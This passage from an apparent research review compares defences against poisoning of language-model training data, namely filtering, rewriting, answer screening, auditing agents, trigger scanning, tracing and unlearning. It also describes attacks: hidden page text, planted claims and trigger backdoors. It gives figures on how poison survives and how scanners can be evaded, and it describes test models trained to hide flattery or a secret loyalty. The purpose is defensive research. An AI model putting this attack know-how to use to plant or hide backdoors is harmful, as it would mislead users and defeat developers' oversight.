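Attackers can also hide text from a page's human readers. NYU Langone's report on the medical attack describes how invisible code on a web page could contain a fake article, which a crawler might then collect. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. A developer could look for such text by comparing a page's code with what a browser displays.

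Website operators can help too. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a publishing program, on 85.2% of pages with comment sections, and its default settings let strangers comment. Changing those defaults would make mass commenting harder on much of the web.

These checks could help developers find obscure falsehoods for the vaccine corpus that ordinary fact-checking misses, although labelled falsehoods would not improve the checks themselves. If the same odd claim appears in new comments on hundreds of unrelated pages, it is worth fact-checking even if no journalist has written about it.

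### Rewriting web text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives the rewriting. They added each of four kinds of poison to between 257 and 310 documents, split the documents into paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents where it survived |
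|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

If the developer trains only on the rewritten text, an attacker who needs 250 gibberish documents would have to get about 21,000 into the corpus before the rewriting. An attacker planting a claim would need about one and a half times as many documents as without the rewriting. A backdoor triggered by ordinary text, such as the invented Larkfield guideline, might also survive, since a good paraphrase keeps names.

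Rewriting could even make a planted claim more convincing, because turning a rumour from a comment section into encyclopedia prose removes the signs of misinformation that Raza and colleagues want models to recognise. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the rewriting model a list of labelled falsehoods and telling it to correct any it finds. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would again mainly cover claims on the list.

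### Screening the answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to check their poisoned models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The software can flag answers that assert relationships the graph does not support.

The method caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful content that is caught) and precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful). Precision was therefore about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Harmful answers would probably be rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

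Screening has two large advantages over immunisation. The developer does not need to know what the attacker planted, and a trigger does not help a false answer get past screening, because the software checks the answer and not the question. Screening also provides a source of information that the attacker does not control, which is necessary under the two-worlds argument. According to NYU Langone, the software runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

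Its weakness is that many subjects lack good databases of this kind. Medicine has them, but even a medical graph may have nothing on a new drug. Corrections from a vaccine corpus could fill some of these gaps. Immunisation could also leave fewer false answers for the software to catch, although both defences are likely to do worst on the same obscure subjects.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for bad behaviour that no user has reported yet. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had learned not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

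At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied passages, which the test model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the test model's internal activity helped less.

The agent did much better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6%. That is encouraging, since pretraining poison also consists of documents. But each of those models had recently trained on 40,000 documents about one behaviour, a far higher concentration than a few hundred poisoned pages among billions. Many of the behaviours also show up in ordinary conversation, while a false claim about a drug appears only if the auditor asks about that drug.

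An auditor could use the labelled falsehoods as a list of subjects to ask the model about. The developer should run this test before immunisation, because afterwards the model will have learned the right answers to those questions, and a good score will be weak evidence about what else it learned.

Finding backdoors requires a different kind of search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. When the prompt contains only the formatting markers that open a chat, such a model may output fragments of that data, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and tests suspicious fragments for signs of a trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often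 enough to activate the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor produced varied output, such as insecure code.

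It may also do worse on backdoors from pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that inexact versions of their trigger soon stopped working during further training on clean data, which would remove one of the signs it relies on. Memorisation can also fail as a sign. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 random samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor.

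Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers in two small fine-tuned models without running the models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, a calculation on the parameters ranked part of the trigger above every other token. Attackers could defeat the method completely by choosing which layers to train, but someone who only publishes web pages cannot choose the layers. It is unclear whether the method would find a trigger learned in pretraining, since Khilar tested backdoors from fine-tuning.

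A successful scan would make immunisation much more useful, because the developer could add the likely trigger it found to the prompts for labelled falsehoods. The model would then train on triggered questions, which a vaccine corpus normally lacks.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If someone notices a suspicious answer, the developer can look for the documents that caused it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches the full training data of several open models, in real time, for word-for-word matches with parts of an answer. This works if the model repeats the attacker's wording, but a model can also state a planted claim in its own words.

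Influence functions are meant to find the sources of an answer even when they share no wording with it. They estimate how the answer would change if the model had trained without a particular document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on models fine-tuned on invented facts, so it was known which documents had taught each fact. A standard method found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. An attacker who plants hundreds of documents would create the same difficulty.

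Part of the problem is that influence scores, like training itself, give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently, including the key words of a planted claim it has learned well. Yu and colleagues stopped giving these words less weight and scored each document only by its most influential words. Their method found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents, and in one test it found all of them.

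Tracing facts to pretraining data is harder. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined the ten sentences that each tracing method ranked as most influential for a given fact. At best, 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as "Paris" and "France" for "Paris is the capital of France". They also retrained a model on Wikipedia after removing the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact it had learned. Its accuracy on well-supported facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because the removal improved its answers to some other questions. Models can evidently get some facts right by guessing or by inferring them from related text. A planted falsehood should be harder to infer, because most related text supports the true answer.

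A plain keyword search is a sensible place to start. It did well in Yu and colleagues' tests, where each fact had distinctive words, and a claim about a particular drug will usually name the drug. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that influence methods did better than keyword search in a test designed to rely less on shared words. Labelled falsehoods do not help with tracing and could make it harder, because they contain the claim too. The developer would need good records of the vaccine corpus to exclude these documents from the results.

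### How the defences compare

The results in the last column come from very different tests, so they do not rank the defences.

| Defence | What the defender must know in advance | Cases covered | Cost | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filtering and deduplication | Nothing about the attack | Crude backdoors, but few fluent claims | Low, since developers already do it | Classifier flagged all of one set of artificial poison |
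| Checks on a page's history and authors | Which text outsiders could have written | All four, if the attacker posts on or alters an existing page | Stored copies of pages, and lost comments | None published |
| Rewriting | Nothing about the attack | Backdoors with artificial text, and about a third of planted claims | Running a language model over the whole corpus | Removed about 99% of gibberish poison |
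| Screening answers | The truth about the subject, from a trusted source | Listed, neighbouring and remote claims, and backdoors that assert falsehoods | A check on every answer | Caught 91.9% of harmful medical content |
| Auditing agents | Nothing, though a list of likely subjects helps | Any claim the agent asks about, but few backdoors | Many conversations with each model | Succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models |
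| Trigger scanning | Nothing about the trigger, but it needs the parameters | Backdoors, mainly those with a fixed response | Running the model many times, without training it | Detected 36 of 41 backdoored models |
| Tracing | A suspicious answer | A claim or backdoor that has already come to light | Access to all the training data, and heavy computation for influence functions | Found every source document in one fine-tuning test |
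| Immunisation | A set of known falsehoods and their corrections | Listed claims, perhaps neighbouring and remote ones, and few backdoors | A short fine-tuning run | Unpoisoned models rejected 76% of new false claims on average |

None of these has a guarantee like that of voting among separately trained models. Planting known backdoors and then repairing them has more experimental support than anything in the table as a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

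### Repairing a claim that has come to light

Immunisation is best suited to cases where someone has already noticed a false answer and established the truth. The developer can then add the planted claim to the vaccine corpus instead of relying on the training to generalise from other falsehoods. The main alternatives are retraining the model without the poisoned data, making it "unlearn" that data, and editing the single fact.

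Retraining is the most thorough defence, because it can also remove related falsehoods and hidden triggers that nobody has noticed. But it is by far the most expensive. The poison is usually scattered through the corpus, so the developer has no clean earlier version of the model to go back to and must repeat all of pretraining.

The developer also has to find the poison first. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that even a retrained model is not a reliable standard of success if some of the poison is still in the data. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so to get down to that number the developer would have to find at least 60% of the poison if an attacker planted 250 documents, and at least 96% if the attacker planted 2,500.

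Unlearning tries to reverse the effect of particular documents on a model without retraining it from scratch, often by training the model to be less likely to produce their text. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data of models that summarise text, then traced the poison and unlearned it. Of the examples they flagged, 92.6% were poison, and the models recovered about 85% of their normal behaviour. Each round took minutes, compared with hours for retraining. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports that existing methods get much worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the poison. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which such methods often failed even though every document they targeted was poison.

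Editing alters the parts of the model that seem to store a fact, so that "this drug is safe in pregnancy" becomes "this drug is harmful in pregnancy". It needs no poisoned documents. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, to implant false facts. They broke each false story into single sentences and edited these into the model one by one. The models often learned one aspect of the story but did not apply it in related tasks, and they stopped asserting it when challenged. Training on varied documents worked much better by both measures. The researchers were inserting falsehoods rather than removing them, but a correction also has to change more than one sentence.

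Editing's main advantage over retraining and unlearning is that the developer needs to know the claim and the truth but not where the poison is. Immunisation shares this advantage, and it should also change the model's beliefs more deeply than an edit if the vaccine corpus includes varied documents that explain the correction and its consequences. The closest evidence is Tian and Rizoiu's correction of planted capitals, which used only true statements, so a developer would still need to test whether adding the labelled falsehood helps.

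These repairs suit different timescales. Screening can block the false answer as soon as somebody adds the correct fact to the trusted source, and immunisation can follow once the developer has written and tested the corrections. Developers train new models regularly, so before the next pretraining run they can remove the poisoned documents they traced, without paying for an extra run.
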